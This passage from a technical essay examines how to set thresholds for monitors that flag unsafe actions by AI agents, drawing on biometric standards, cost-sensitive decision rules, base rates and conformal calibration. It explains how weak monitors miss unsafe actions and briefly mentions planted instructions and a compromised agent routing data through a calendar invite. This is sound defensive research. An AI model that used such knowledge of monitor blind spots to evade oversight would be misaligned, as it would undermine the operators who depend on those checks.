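Few operators face that worst case. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe and that d′ is 0.5. At the equal-error threshold, the monitor misclassifies about 40% of actions. Allowing every action would be wrong only for the 1% that are unsafe, so if every error counts the same, the equal-error threshold is far worse than having no monitor.

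Letting an agent delete a colleague's work is usually worse than making it wait for approval to list some files. The EER does not account for this difference, because it sets the two error rates equal regardless of how bad each kind of error is or how rare unsafe actions are.

At the equal error rate, an agent monitor raises frequent false alarms even when it separates safe and unsafe actions well. With d′ = 3, it flags 6.7% of safe actions. If the flags are independent, half of tasks with ten safe actions will have at least one false alarm. With d′ = 0.5, only about 0.6% of such tasks would finish without one.

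Another practical problem is that an operator has to choose a threshold in advance, whereas evaluators normally find the EER using whichever threshold balances the errors on the test data. A system with a very low EER can still have a high error rate in use if its developers estimated the threshold badly, according to *Benchmarking Quality-Dependent and Cost-Sensitive Score-Level Multimodal Biometric Fusion Algorithms* (2021).

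### What biometric standards require

Biometric standards generally limit how often a system may accept an impostor, and then call for measuring how many genuine users it rejects at that threshold. Grother says the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy, and describes the false match rate (FMR) as the instrument of security policy.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which govern how people sign in to US government services, require biometric systems to have an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better but only recommend an FNMR below 5%. They also require one fixed threshold for everybody, and the system must meet the FMR limit for every demographic group at that threshold.

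According to Biometric Update's *NIST intros new changes to federal system authentication guidelines*, an earlier draft required both an equal error rate (EER) and an FMR of 1 in 1,000 or better. The current accuracy requirements contain no EER, and NIST has made the FMR limit ten times stricter. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the stricter limit to improved technology and a wish to match other standards, such as those of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in technology.

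The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) describes how a laboratory checks such a limit. The vendor chooses a threshold that corresponds to the FAR it claims, and the threshold must stay fixed during the test. The laboratory then measures both error rates at that threshold. The system passes only if the upper end of an 80% confidence interval around the measured rate is below the limit.

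| | Impostors accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, sign-in to government services | 1 in 10,000 or better (required) | Under 5% (recommended) |
| FIDO Alliance, sign-in, stricter laboratory test | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 5% |
| FIDO Alliance, sign-in, basic laboratory test | Under 1 in 100, with the vendor attesting to 1 in 10,000 | Under 7%, with the vendor attesting to 5% |
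| FIDO Alliance, matching a selfie to an identity document, higher level | Under 1 in 3,000 | Under 5% or 7%, depending on how the system obtains the document photo |

FIDO's document is inconsistent about which certification levels need the stricter sign-in test. Its summary table lists levels 1+ and 2+, but its text applies the limit of 1 in 10,000 to levels 2 and 2+. The table is more plausible, because level 2 requires only 25 test subjects, who form 300 pairs, too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000.

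NIST's face recognition evaluation, which ranks algorithms but does not certify them, uses a much lower false match rate (FMR). Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the default FMR is 1 in a million. Developers compete for the lowest false non-match rate (FNMR) at that setting. On photographs taken at border crossings, an algorithm from Iris ID rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs and ranked 112th among more than 350 entries.

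These requirements share a method of measurement, ISO's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), also known as ISO/IEC 19795-1. It defines the error rates and sets out how to test for and report them. Its table of contents has separate headings for FMR, FNMR and the DET plot, but none for the equal error rate.

Brümmer and colleagues criticize fixing the FMR as a crude way of accounting for costs and base rates, and argue that a badly chosen rate does the same damage as a badly chosen cost. They would rather have the operator state the costs and the base rate and derive the threshold from them. This is sound advice for a single operator who can estimate both. But a standards body cannot know how many impostors each service will face, so a limit on FMR is useful because a laboratory can test it without knowing where the product will be used.

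### Why rejecting 5% of genuine users is tolerable

A biometric system can tolerate a false non-match rate of 5% because rejected users don't lose access for good. They usually just try again, perhaps in better light or with a dry finger. NIST also requires an alternative that doesn't use biometrics, such as a password, and allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device the user has.

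Retries help impostors too, so NIST limits them. A system may allow five failed attempts in a row, or ten if it can detect fakes such as a printed photograph. It must then wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and it must turn off biometric sign-in after 50 failures in total, or 100 if it can detect fakes. If the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and attempts are independent, an impostor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting in within five attempts and about a 1 in 200 chance within 50.

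Claude Code's auto mode similarly calls in a human after repeated refusals. But retrying helps an agent with a legitimate purpose less than it helps a legitimate user of a biometric system, because a second photograph is a new measurement, while a safe command resubmitted unchanged will probably get much the same score. Rewording the command may change its score, but rewording can help an unsafe command just as easily.

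### Monitors usually fix the other error

Researchers who evaluate monitors for AI systems tend to limit false alarms and then measure how many unsafe cases the monitor catches. Gao, Chegini and colleagues, Na and Karne all did this. In biometric terms, they fixed the FNMR and reported the FMR.

Biometric systems seldom run at the equal error rate partly because one kind of example is easier to collect, and engineers fix the error rate that they can measure well. Brümmer and colleagues describe a popular way of setting a threshold for voice recognition that uses only impostor scores, because these are often easier to collect than genuine ones. Agents take thousands of safe actions every working day, so engineers fix the error rate on safe actions.

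The consequences of errors also differ. A person signs in a few times a day and can tolerate an occasional second try. False alarms on an agent's actions add up over a task, so a rate that would be unremarkable at a login screen can stop the agent's work.

### What happens when a monitor copies biometrics

An operator worried about security might still want to follow the biometric example and fix the miss rate at a low value. Whether that is feasible depends on how well the scores separate safe from unsafe actions. In the bell-curve model, a system that accepts 1 in 10,000 impostors and rejects 5% of genuine users has a d′ of z(0.9999) + z(0.95), which is about 5.4. That figure is rough because it depends on the extreme tails of the curves, where real scores are least likely to fit the model, but it indicates how little overlap there must be to meet the biometric standards.

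For a monitor with d′ = 0.5, a miss rate of 1% requires Φ(t − 0.5) = 0.01, so the threshold t is −1.83. The false-alarm rate, the share of safe actions the monitor would block, is then 1 − Φ(−1.83), or about 97%. The table gives this rate for these and other settings.

| Threshold chosen so that | d′ = 5.4 | d′ = 3 | d′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates are equal | 0.4% | 6.7% | 40% |
| 1% of unsafe actions get through | 0.1% | 25% | 97% |
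| 0.01% of unsafe actions get through | 5% | 76% | 99.9% |

In the left-hand column, both error rates stay low whichever one the operator fixes. In the right-hand column, if the operator imposes the biometric standard of 1 in 10,000, the agent can do almost nothing. If the operator instead fixes the false-alarm rate at 1%, the same monitor lets 97% of unsafe actions through.

### Identical twins

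Biometrics has its own case of heavy overlap. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested face recognition algorithms on photographs of twins, most of them taken at festivals for twins in the United States. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it falsely matched 1 in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people of the same sex. At that threshold, five of the most accurate algorithms gave these results:

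| Pair | Share falsely matched |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3% to 16% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78% to 85% |
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |

The same algorithms failed to match only about 0.2% of genuine pairs in a general set of police photographs, which is excellent by the usual measures. Hanaoka and colleagues judged it impractical to raise the threshold enough to distinguish twins, because false non-matches would rise so much that the system would be useless. Algorithms that did well on ordinary photographs were no better with same-sex twins, and the few that could distinguish identical twins also failed to match genuine pairs.

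They suggested using more information. High-resolution photographs show pores and skin texture, which differ between twins, and a patented method from 2004 could tell twins apart this way. Many current algorithms lose this detail because they first shrink or compress the image to save time. A monitor that is never given the policy or the approval record likewise lacks information it needs to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

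The experiment also shows that an FMR describes a particular population of impostors, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 among strangers is almost no help in predicting the rate among brothers. The rate also varies among strangers, though less. Grother tested one algorithm at a single threshold with a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35 from the same country, the rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the country. An overall miss rate for a monitor can hide similar variation. If a test set consists mostly of flagrant attacks, the monitor may catch nearly all of them and still miss nearly every unauthorized refund, because those look just like authorized ones.

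### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Some biometric practices carry over easily to agents, however well or poorly the scores separate safe actions from unsafe ones. An evaluator can fix the threshold before testing, report both error rates at that threshold, and state whether the rates refer to single attempts or whole transactions. An operator can limit retries and provide another route for legitimate work that the system has blocked.

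Impostor comparisons are easier to produce than examples of unsafe agent actions. A laboratory can create one by comparing stored samples from two people, such as images of their faces, without anyone attempting fraud. FIDO Alliance rules call for 245 test subjects in the stricter test, who form 29,890 pairs. For a study of demographic differences, NIST had 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. But pairing unsafe actions with one another produces no new examples, so fifty recorded incidents provide only fifty. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would therefore be hard to verify for an agent monitor, even if the monitor achieved it.

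These impostors also make no effort to deceive. The false accept rate counts people who present their own face or finger in place of someone else's, and the FIDO Alliance cautions that it gives no information about a determined attacker. ISO also excludes deliberate subversion from its testing standard. FIDO tests fakes separately and sets far looser limits for them. Depending on the certification level, a system may accept up to 7% or 15% of attacks of a given type, compared with 0.01% of ordinary impostors in the stricter test. The figure for fakes is the fairer comparison when an attacker plants instructions for an agent and words them to look like legitimate business.

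Biometric systems commonly deal with fakes by adding a second detector with its own threshold, and accept a person only if both detectors do. This turns away more genuine users. If each detector independently rejects 5% of them, together they reject 9.75%. Kinnunen and colleagues argue for evaluating the pair as a whole, since earlier work found that the detector of fakes that performs best on its own doesn't always protect the system best.

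The deepest difference is that a change in company policy can alter the correct label for an agent's action, but not whether two photographs show the same person. Biometric labels are sometimes wrong, but someone could in principle look up the right answer. In the twins data, for example, some participants had received new identifiers when they returned in a later year, so correct matches looked like false ones. If someone revokes a permission, an agent's action can move from the safe curve to the unsafe one overnight without any change in its text. A miss rate measured under last month's policy may therefore not describe this month's.

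## How do the costs of errors and the rarity of unsafe actions fix the threshold?

Brümmer and colleagues recommend calculating the threshold from the costs of errors and the base rate of unsafe actions, which is simple if the distribution of the monitor's scores is known. But when safe and unsafe scores overlap heavily, the best choice is often to ignore the score and make the same decision for every action.

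### The rule of least expected cost

Let C_miss be the cost of allowing an unsafe action and C_FA the cost of flagging a safe one. Suppose that an action with a certain score has probability p of being unsafe. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

- p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the operator should flag every action with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe.

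This form needs calibrated probabilities, which many monitors don't provide. The other form uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how often unsafe and safe actions produce a given score. By Bayes' theorem, the odds p / (1 − p) equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by base rate / (1 − base rate). Substituting this into the first form gives the rule:

- flag when likelihood ratio > (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

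The right-hand side rises as false alarms become more costly and as unsafe actions become rarer.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the probability form of the threshold for classifiers in general. One consequence is that it can be right to treat a case as bad even when it is probably good, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

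Correct decisions can also have good or bad consequences. For example, blocking an attack may expose the attacker. Elkan's formula accounts for these consequences by using two differences. C_FA is how much worse it is to flag a safe action than to allow it, and C_miss is how much worse it is to allow an unsafe action than to flag it. However many consequences the operator lists, they affect the threshold only through the ratio of C_FA to C_miss.

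*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats a slightly different case, in which escalating a decision to a person costs the same whether or not the action would have been wrong. The threshold is then the cost of escalating divided by the cost of a wrong action. If a wrong action costs 1,000 times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,001, so the difference between the two cases matters only when the two costs are close.

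### NIST's detection cost function

The same reasoning can score a detector as well as set its threshold. In the speaker recognition tests planned by NIST (2024), a system has to decide whether a particular person, the target, is present in a recording. The target corresponds to an unsafe action here, because it is what the system is meant to detect. NIST scores the decisions with a detection cost function:

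- detection cost = C_miss × base rate × miss rate + C_FA × (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

It then divides the result by the cost of always answering "yes" or always answering "no", whichever is lower. A perfect system scores 0, and a system that scores 1 is no more useful than one that ignores the recording.

NIST gives both errors a cost of 1 and averages the results for base rates of 1% and 0.5%. Each system must report the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so NIST can calculate the thresholds, ln 99 = 4.6 and ln 199 = 5.3, before seeing any scores. NIST also calculates the cost at the threshold that works best on the test data. If that cost is much lower than the cost at the preset thresholds, the system can tell speakers apart but its scores are poor estimates of the likelihood ratio.

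These parameters are choices. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) lists updated cost parameters among the new features of that year's test.

### A worked case with one unsafe action in 1,000

Return to the model of two equal bell curves, with d′ = 0.5 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Putting that model's likelihood ratio, e^(d′t − d′²/2), into the rule gives a best threshold of:

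- t = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(C_FA / C_miss) × 999]

Suppose a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms. The expression in square brackets is then 0.999 and its logarithm is almost zero, so the best threshold is about 0.25, close to the equal-error point, where both error rates are 40%. If each false alarm costs 1, false alarms and misses each add about 401 to the expected cost per 1,000 actions, for a total of 802. Allowing everything would cost 1,000 and blocking everything 999, so the monitor reduces the expected cost by about 20%.

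The table repeats the calculation for other costs. The last column compares the monitor with the cheaper of allowing everything and blocking everything.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Safe actions flagged | Unsafe actions flagged | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.85 | under 0.0001% | under 0.001% | practically none |
| 500 | 1.63 | 5% | 13% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 40% | 60% | 20% |
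| 2,000 | −1.14 | 87% | 95% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | −4.36 | over 99.999% | over 99.9999% | practically none |

The best rule allows nearly every action at a cost of 100 and blocks nearly every action at a cost of 10,000. In both cases, the score changes almost no decisions.

An action has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe before the monitor scores it. A score of 2.33, which only 1% of safe actions exceed, raises that chance to 0.28%, and a score of −2.33 lowers it to 0.03%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for flagging an action is a 1% chance that it is unsafe, and almost no action reaches it. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the cut-off is 0.01%, and almost every action exceeds it. A score changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the cut-off, and scores move the probability very little when safe and unsafe actions score almost alike.

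Heavy overlap therefore narrows the range of error costs for which the monitor is useful. With d′ = 0.5, it saves at least 10% only if a miss is between about 750 and 1,330 times as bad as a false alarm. With d′ = 3, it does so if a miss is between about half as bad and 1.8 million times as bad.

### When unsafe actions are rare, most alarms are false

Rarity also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

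Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. If a detector caught all 20 and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 of the others, 66% of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share would be 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson found published results for several detectors whose false-alarm rates were 10 to 1,000 times too high for this network.

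The share of alarms that are real, also called precision, is:

- precision = (base rate × detection rate) / [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

For an agent with one unsafe action in 1,000, the bell-curve model gives these figures:

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 3 | 1% | 75% | 7.0% (1 in 14) |
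| d′ = 3 | 5% | 91% | 1.8% (1 in 56) |
| d′ = 0.5 | 1% | 3.4% | 0.34% (1 in 300) |
| d′ = 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 0.15% (1 in 670) |

Even the good monitor mostly raises false alarms. Its threshold may still be right, because an operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should accept hundreds of false alarms to prevent one miss. But this calculation assumes that every false alarm is equally bad and that every flag stops the action. Both assumptions may fail if people have to respond to the alarms. Axelsson argues that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all alarms, including real ones. His evidence came from power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had yet run such experiments on intrusion detection.

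Precision therefore matters most when a person reviews the flags. A system that blocks automatically stops the 300th flagged action as reliably as the first, although its users may switch it off. According to *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that carry out authorized hacking, a miss lets the agent act outside its permitted targets, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate command to a human. Many false alarms together, however, may cause approval fatigue.

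OpenAI faced this choice with an automated code reviewer, which comments on proposed changes to software. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) weigh the expected benefit of each comment against the damage of a false alarm and the effort of having a human check it. They deliberately let the reviewer miss some faults so that more of its comments would be correct, reasoning that people bypass a noisy system. Within OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. An agent monitor could hardly match that if one action in 1,000 is unsafe, because faults in new code are far more common. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent in the cloud.

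### When the cost of a harm is hard to state

Few operators could say whether leaking a customer list is as bad as 500 needless interruptions or 5,000, so a rule that requires such a number may seem precise only because someone made the number up.

An operator can instead try a range of costs and see whether the decision changes. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for the decision whether to offer a donated kidney outside the usual order of patients, reporting the average cost of decisions at seven preset cost ratios between the two kinds of error, from 0.1 to 9. In the worked case above, if a miss is as bad as more than 2,500 false alarms, blocking everything loses at most 1% compared with the best threshold. The same is true of allowing everything if a miss is as bad as fewer than 400. An estimate as rough as 5,000 to 50,000 is therefore enough to justify blocking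 everything.

Between those limits, the exact cost matters a lot. *Act or Escalate?* proves that the expected cost rises as the cut-off moves away from the best one in either direction. It rises faster when more actions have probabilities between the chosen cut-off and the best one. When scores overlap heavily, nearly all the probabilities lie close together, so a small mistake in the cut-off changes many decisions.

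Suppose that a miss is actually as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but the operator assumes 500 or 2,000. With d′ = 0.5, the saving falls from 20% to about 8%. With d′ = 3, it falls only from 87% to 86%. The objection that we don't know how bad each error is is therefore much more serious for a weak monitor than for a good one, although a weak monitor also has a smaller saving to lose.

### Setting the threshold by severity

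A single value for C_miss also treats every unsafe action as equally harmful. Elkan's example of card payments shows how to avoid this. Refusing a fraudulent payment of x dollars brings the bank a benefit of $20, since it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. The differences are therefore 20 + 0.02x for a false alarm and 20 + x for a miss, and the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds:

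- (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The cut-off is 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 3.8% for $1,000. The same model estimates the probability for all three.

Operators can seldom put a number on the harm an agent's action would do, but they can rank actions by their effects. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of compromised agents on a seven-level scale, based on whether an action is reversible, whether it affects anyone besides the user, and whether it gives someone new access. Reversibility and new access depend only on the tool. In the test environment, for example, deleting a file is irreversible and sharing one always expands access. An operator can therefore determine these two properties before the action runs.

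A ranking doesn't measure how much worse one level is than the next, so the costs in this table are invented. The table covers the four middle levels of the scale and assumes that one action in 1,000 is unsafe at each level.

| Effect of the action | Assumed cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag above this probability | Safe actions flagged, d′ = 3 | Safe actions flagged, d′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
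| Reversible, affects only the user | 10 | 9.1% | 0.1% | practically none |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | 100 | 1.0% | 1.2% | practically none |
| Reaches another party or shared data | 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 40% |
| Grants access or privileges | 10,000 | 0.01% | 23% | practically all |

With d′ = 3, the monitor's score affects decisions at every severity level, but with d′ = 0.5 it matters at only one. At the other levels, the policy applies a fixed rule to each type of action. This is still better than using one threshold for all actions, because the policy uses information about severity that the score doesn't contain.

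A monitor that is strict about severe actions may still flag few actions overall if severe ones are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible. A monitor with d′ = 0.5 that examined only those calls at its equal-error threshold would flag about 0.3% of all actions and catch 60% of the unsafe irreversible ones. Claude, Anthropic's own model, judged which calls were irreversible, and it saw each call in isolation. The irreversible share could also be much higher for an agent that mainly sends emails.

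The severity grades need checking too. In Owiredu-Ashley's test, three language models graded 188 recorded episodes and matched a rule-based grader 86% to 97% of the time. But all three missed chains of escalating harm, such as copying a file to an outsider and then deleting the original, and graded them by the worst single step. Grading by the tool's name alone is also risky. When a defence removed the email tool, one agent still reached the attacker's address by adding it to a calendar invitation.

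### When the base rate is unknown or changes

The rule needs a base rate, which is hard to estimate when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 actions and find ten unsafe ones. The 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000 actions. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold for d′ = 0.5 would flag 4% of safe actions at the lower end of that interval and 83% at the upper end. For d′ = 3, it would flag 4% and 10%.

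The number of alerts a monitor raises is a poor estimate of the number of unsafe actions. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of records of the agents' work over about five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. That is a rate of at most about 1 in 10,000. Staff triggered many of the alerts in deliberate tests, which inflates the rate, while any unsafe behaviour the monitor missed would make it too low.

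Estimates from a benchmark can be even further off, because benchmarks often contain roughly as many unsafe examples as safe ones. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Suppose a monitor is well calibrated on a test set that is half unsafe, and gives an action an 80% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 4 to 1. If only one action in 1,000 is unsafe in use, the odds become 4 to 999, or about 0.4%. An operator who applied a 1% cut-off to the uncorrected figure would flag the action by mistake.

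The same correction lets an operator adjust to a new base rate without retraining the monitor. If a wave of attacks raises the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold for d′ = 0.5 drops from 4.85 to 0.23. The monitor goes from flagging practically nothing to flagging 41% of safe actions. Elkan's correction assumes that only the proportion of unsafe actions has changed, and not the distribution of scores within each group. New kinds of attack may well violate that assumption.

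### Capping one error instead

An operator who can't estimate the costs or the base rate can use the Neyman–Pearson approach, which caps one error rate and minimizes the other. Biometric standards cap the rate of accepted impostors, while most research on monitors caps the false-alarm rate. For agent monitors, Gao describes one method that maximizes detection under a cap on false alarms and another that weighs declared benefits and costs. Gao uses the first because the experiments didn't measure costs.

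Setting a threshold to cap false alarms requires no unsafe examples, although meeting the cap reliably with a small calibration set takes some further statistics. The cap does not limit how many unsafe actions are missed.

Nor does a cap avoid the question of costs. Every threshold is the best one for some ratio of costs, and the operator can work out which by reading the rule backwards:

- implied C_miss / C_FA = [(1 − base rate) / base rate] / likelihood ratio at the threshold

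For d′ = 0.5, the likelihood ratio at a 1% false-alarm rate is 2.83. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, an operator who caps false alarms at 1% is treating a miss as about as bad as 350 false alarms. If one in 10,000 is unsafe, the figure is about 3,500. If the operator believes a miss is 100 times worse than the cap implies, the cap is far too tight, and minimizing expected cost would mean blocking almost every action.

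Like the cost of an error, a cap on false alarms can vary with severity. Gao points out that a cap on the overall false-alarm rate doesn't limit the rate for each kind of task, and that an operator could cap the rate for the worst-affected kind or set a separate cap for each. An agent that mostly edits files and occasionally sends payments could have a cap of 0.1% for edits and 20% for payments. If payments make up 1% of its actions, the overall false-alarm rate would still be at most about 0.3%.

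## How can a threshold be set with few or no unsafe examples?

Anomaly detection sets a threshold from safe actions alone by learning what normal cases look like and flagging whatever falls outside that range. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) imagine a company that has acquired an expensive set of clean examples and wants to catch outliers in future data without too many false alarms.

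An operator can calibrate an agent monitor's threshold using the scores of actions that reviewers have confirmed as safe. The operator sets the threshold high enough that few of these scores reach it. How high depends on how sure the operator wants to be that false alarms will stay within the allowed rate.

### The plain quantile

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 safe scores and the false-alarm rate must not exceed 1%. The obvious method is to sort the scores from lowest to highest and put the threshold just above the 990th, so that the monitor flags the top ten.

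Those ten are 1% of the sample, but not necessarily 1% of future safe actions. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 scores each, about half safe and half unsafe, from two bell curves with d′ = 2. In each set, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the safe scores. They knew the true curves, so they could calculate each threshold's true false-alarm rate. Only about half of the thresholds met the 5% limit. Choosing thresholds by cross-validation, which averaged the false-alarm rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

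### The (n + 1) correction

Split conformal prediction makes a small correction to this method. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use it to build sets of plausible labels for an image, and Bates and colleagues apply it to outliers. For n safe scores and a budget of α, the operator calculates a rank k, rounding up to a whole number:

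- k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The monitor then flags any action that scores above the k-th lowest safe score.

This works because the next safe action's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 when ranked with the n calibration scores, provided all n + 1 scores come from the same source and none are tied. The new score therefore exceeds the k-th lowest calibration score with probability (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1), and the formula for k keeps this probability at or below α.

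With 1,000 scores and a 1% budget, k is 991, so the monitor flags nine of the calibration scores instead of ten. With 99 scores, k is 99 and the threshold lies just above the highest score. The next safe action has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding that score. With 98 scores, k is still 99, but there is no 99th score. The next safe action has a 1 in 99 chance of exceeding even the highest of the 98, which is more than the 1% budget allows. A 1% budget therefore requires at least 99 safe examples.

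The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that a method that works on average for many researchers with different data sets may not satisfy any one of them. An operator has only one calibration set, and the resulting threshold may give a true rate above α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true rate around α as about α(1 − α) / (n + 2), where n is the number of calibration examples. When α is 1%, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point with 99 examples, 0.3 with 1,000 and 0.1 with 10,000.

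### A guarantee for one calibration set

Tong and colleagues use a stricter rule, which limits the chance that the operator's own threshold exceeds the false-alarm budget. Suppose the budget is 1% and the operator sets the threshold just above the highest of n safe scores. The threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 1% only if all n scores fell below the cut-off that exactly 1% of all safe actions exceed. The chance of this is 0.99^n, or 37% for 99 safe examples. To be at least 95% confident of meeting the budget, the operator needs at least 299.

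With more examples, the threshold can sit below the highest score. If it lies just above the k-th lowest, then:

- chance of breaking the budget ≤ Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The operator picks the smallest k that keeps this sum at or below the risk they accept, such as 5%. The table compares the three rules for 1,000 safe scores and a 1% budget.

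| Rule | Calibration scores flagged | Average true false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 10 | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| High-probability, 95% confidence | 4 | 0.5% | 3% |

The extra confidence means detecting fewer unsafe actions. In the bell-curve model with d′ = 3, lowering the true false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the detection rate from 75% to 66%.

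The smallest usable calibration set grows quickly as the budget shrinks:

| False-alarm budget | Conformal rule | High-probability rule, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

Tong and colleagues print 45 instead of 29 for a 10% budget at 95% confidence. They appear to have swapped the correct figure with the one for a 5% budget at 90% confidence.

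Their rule also requires the operator to fix the budget in advance. If the operator tries several budgets and keeps the most attractive result, the stated confidence no longer holds. Bates and colleagues derive a bound that holds for every threshold at once, so the operator can look at the scores before choosing one, but such stronger guarantees sometimes reduce detection.

### What the guarantees assume

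None of these rules requires bell-shaped scores or a good monitor, but they all require future safe actions to resemble those in the calibration set. The conformal rule requires only that all orderings of the calibration scores and the new score be equally likely. The high-probability rule requires independent scores from a single distribution.

Actions from the same session are seldom independent. A thousand actions from 20 sessions may provide little more information than 20 independent examples, because one unusual task can produce dozens of high scores. Gao had this problem with a web-browsing agent. The test data alone contained 2,237 scored moments, but the calibration set covered only 23 independent kinds of safe task, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget. Gao therefore set no threshold, and did not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

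Even with enough examples, the guarantee fails if the data distribution shifts. In Gao's test with planted instructions, a threshold certified to flag at most 10% of safe cases flagged 18.7% of them. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 500 tries.

Tied scores are a smaller problem. The rules flag only scores strictly above the chosen calibration score, so ties make them flag fewer actions. But if more than 1% of safe actions receive the maximum score, a monitor with a 1% budget may never raise an alarm.

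### Budgets smaller than the data can resolve

An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 but has only 1,000 safe scores can't use any of these rules, but can extrapolate using extreme value theory. Dutch authorities faced a similar problem after the North Sea flood of 1953, when they needed dikes higher than almost any future wave, including ones larger than any on record.

Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, apply one such method, called peaks over threshold, to streams of data. It starts from a preliminary cut-off u, which they set at the 98th percentile. The method subtracts u from every score above it and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. A mathematical theorem says that, for most common distributions, the excesses approach this curve as u rises. The curve has a scale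 σ and a shape γ, where a positive γ means that very high scores are relatively common and a negative γ means that scores have an upper limit. If N of the n scores exceed u, the threshold for a budget q is:

- threshold = u + (σ/γ) × [(qn/N)^(−γ) − 1]

If u is too low, the fit includes ordinary scores that don't follow the curve, and if u is too high, too few excesses remain for a stable fit.

The threshold depends heavily on γ. Of 1,000 scores, 20 lie above the 98th percentile. If the fit gives γ = 0, the threshold for a false-alarm budget of 1 in 10,000 is u + 5.3σ. If σ is right but the true γ is 0.2, the real false-alarm rate is about 5.4 in 10,000. If the true γ is −0.2, no safe action reaches the threshold, so it is higher than it needs to be. With 20 excesses, the standard error of γ is about 0.2, so errors of this size are common.

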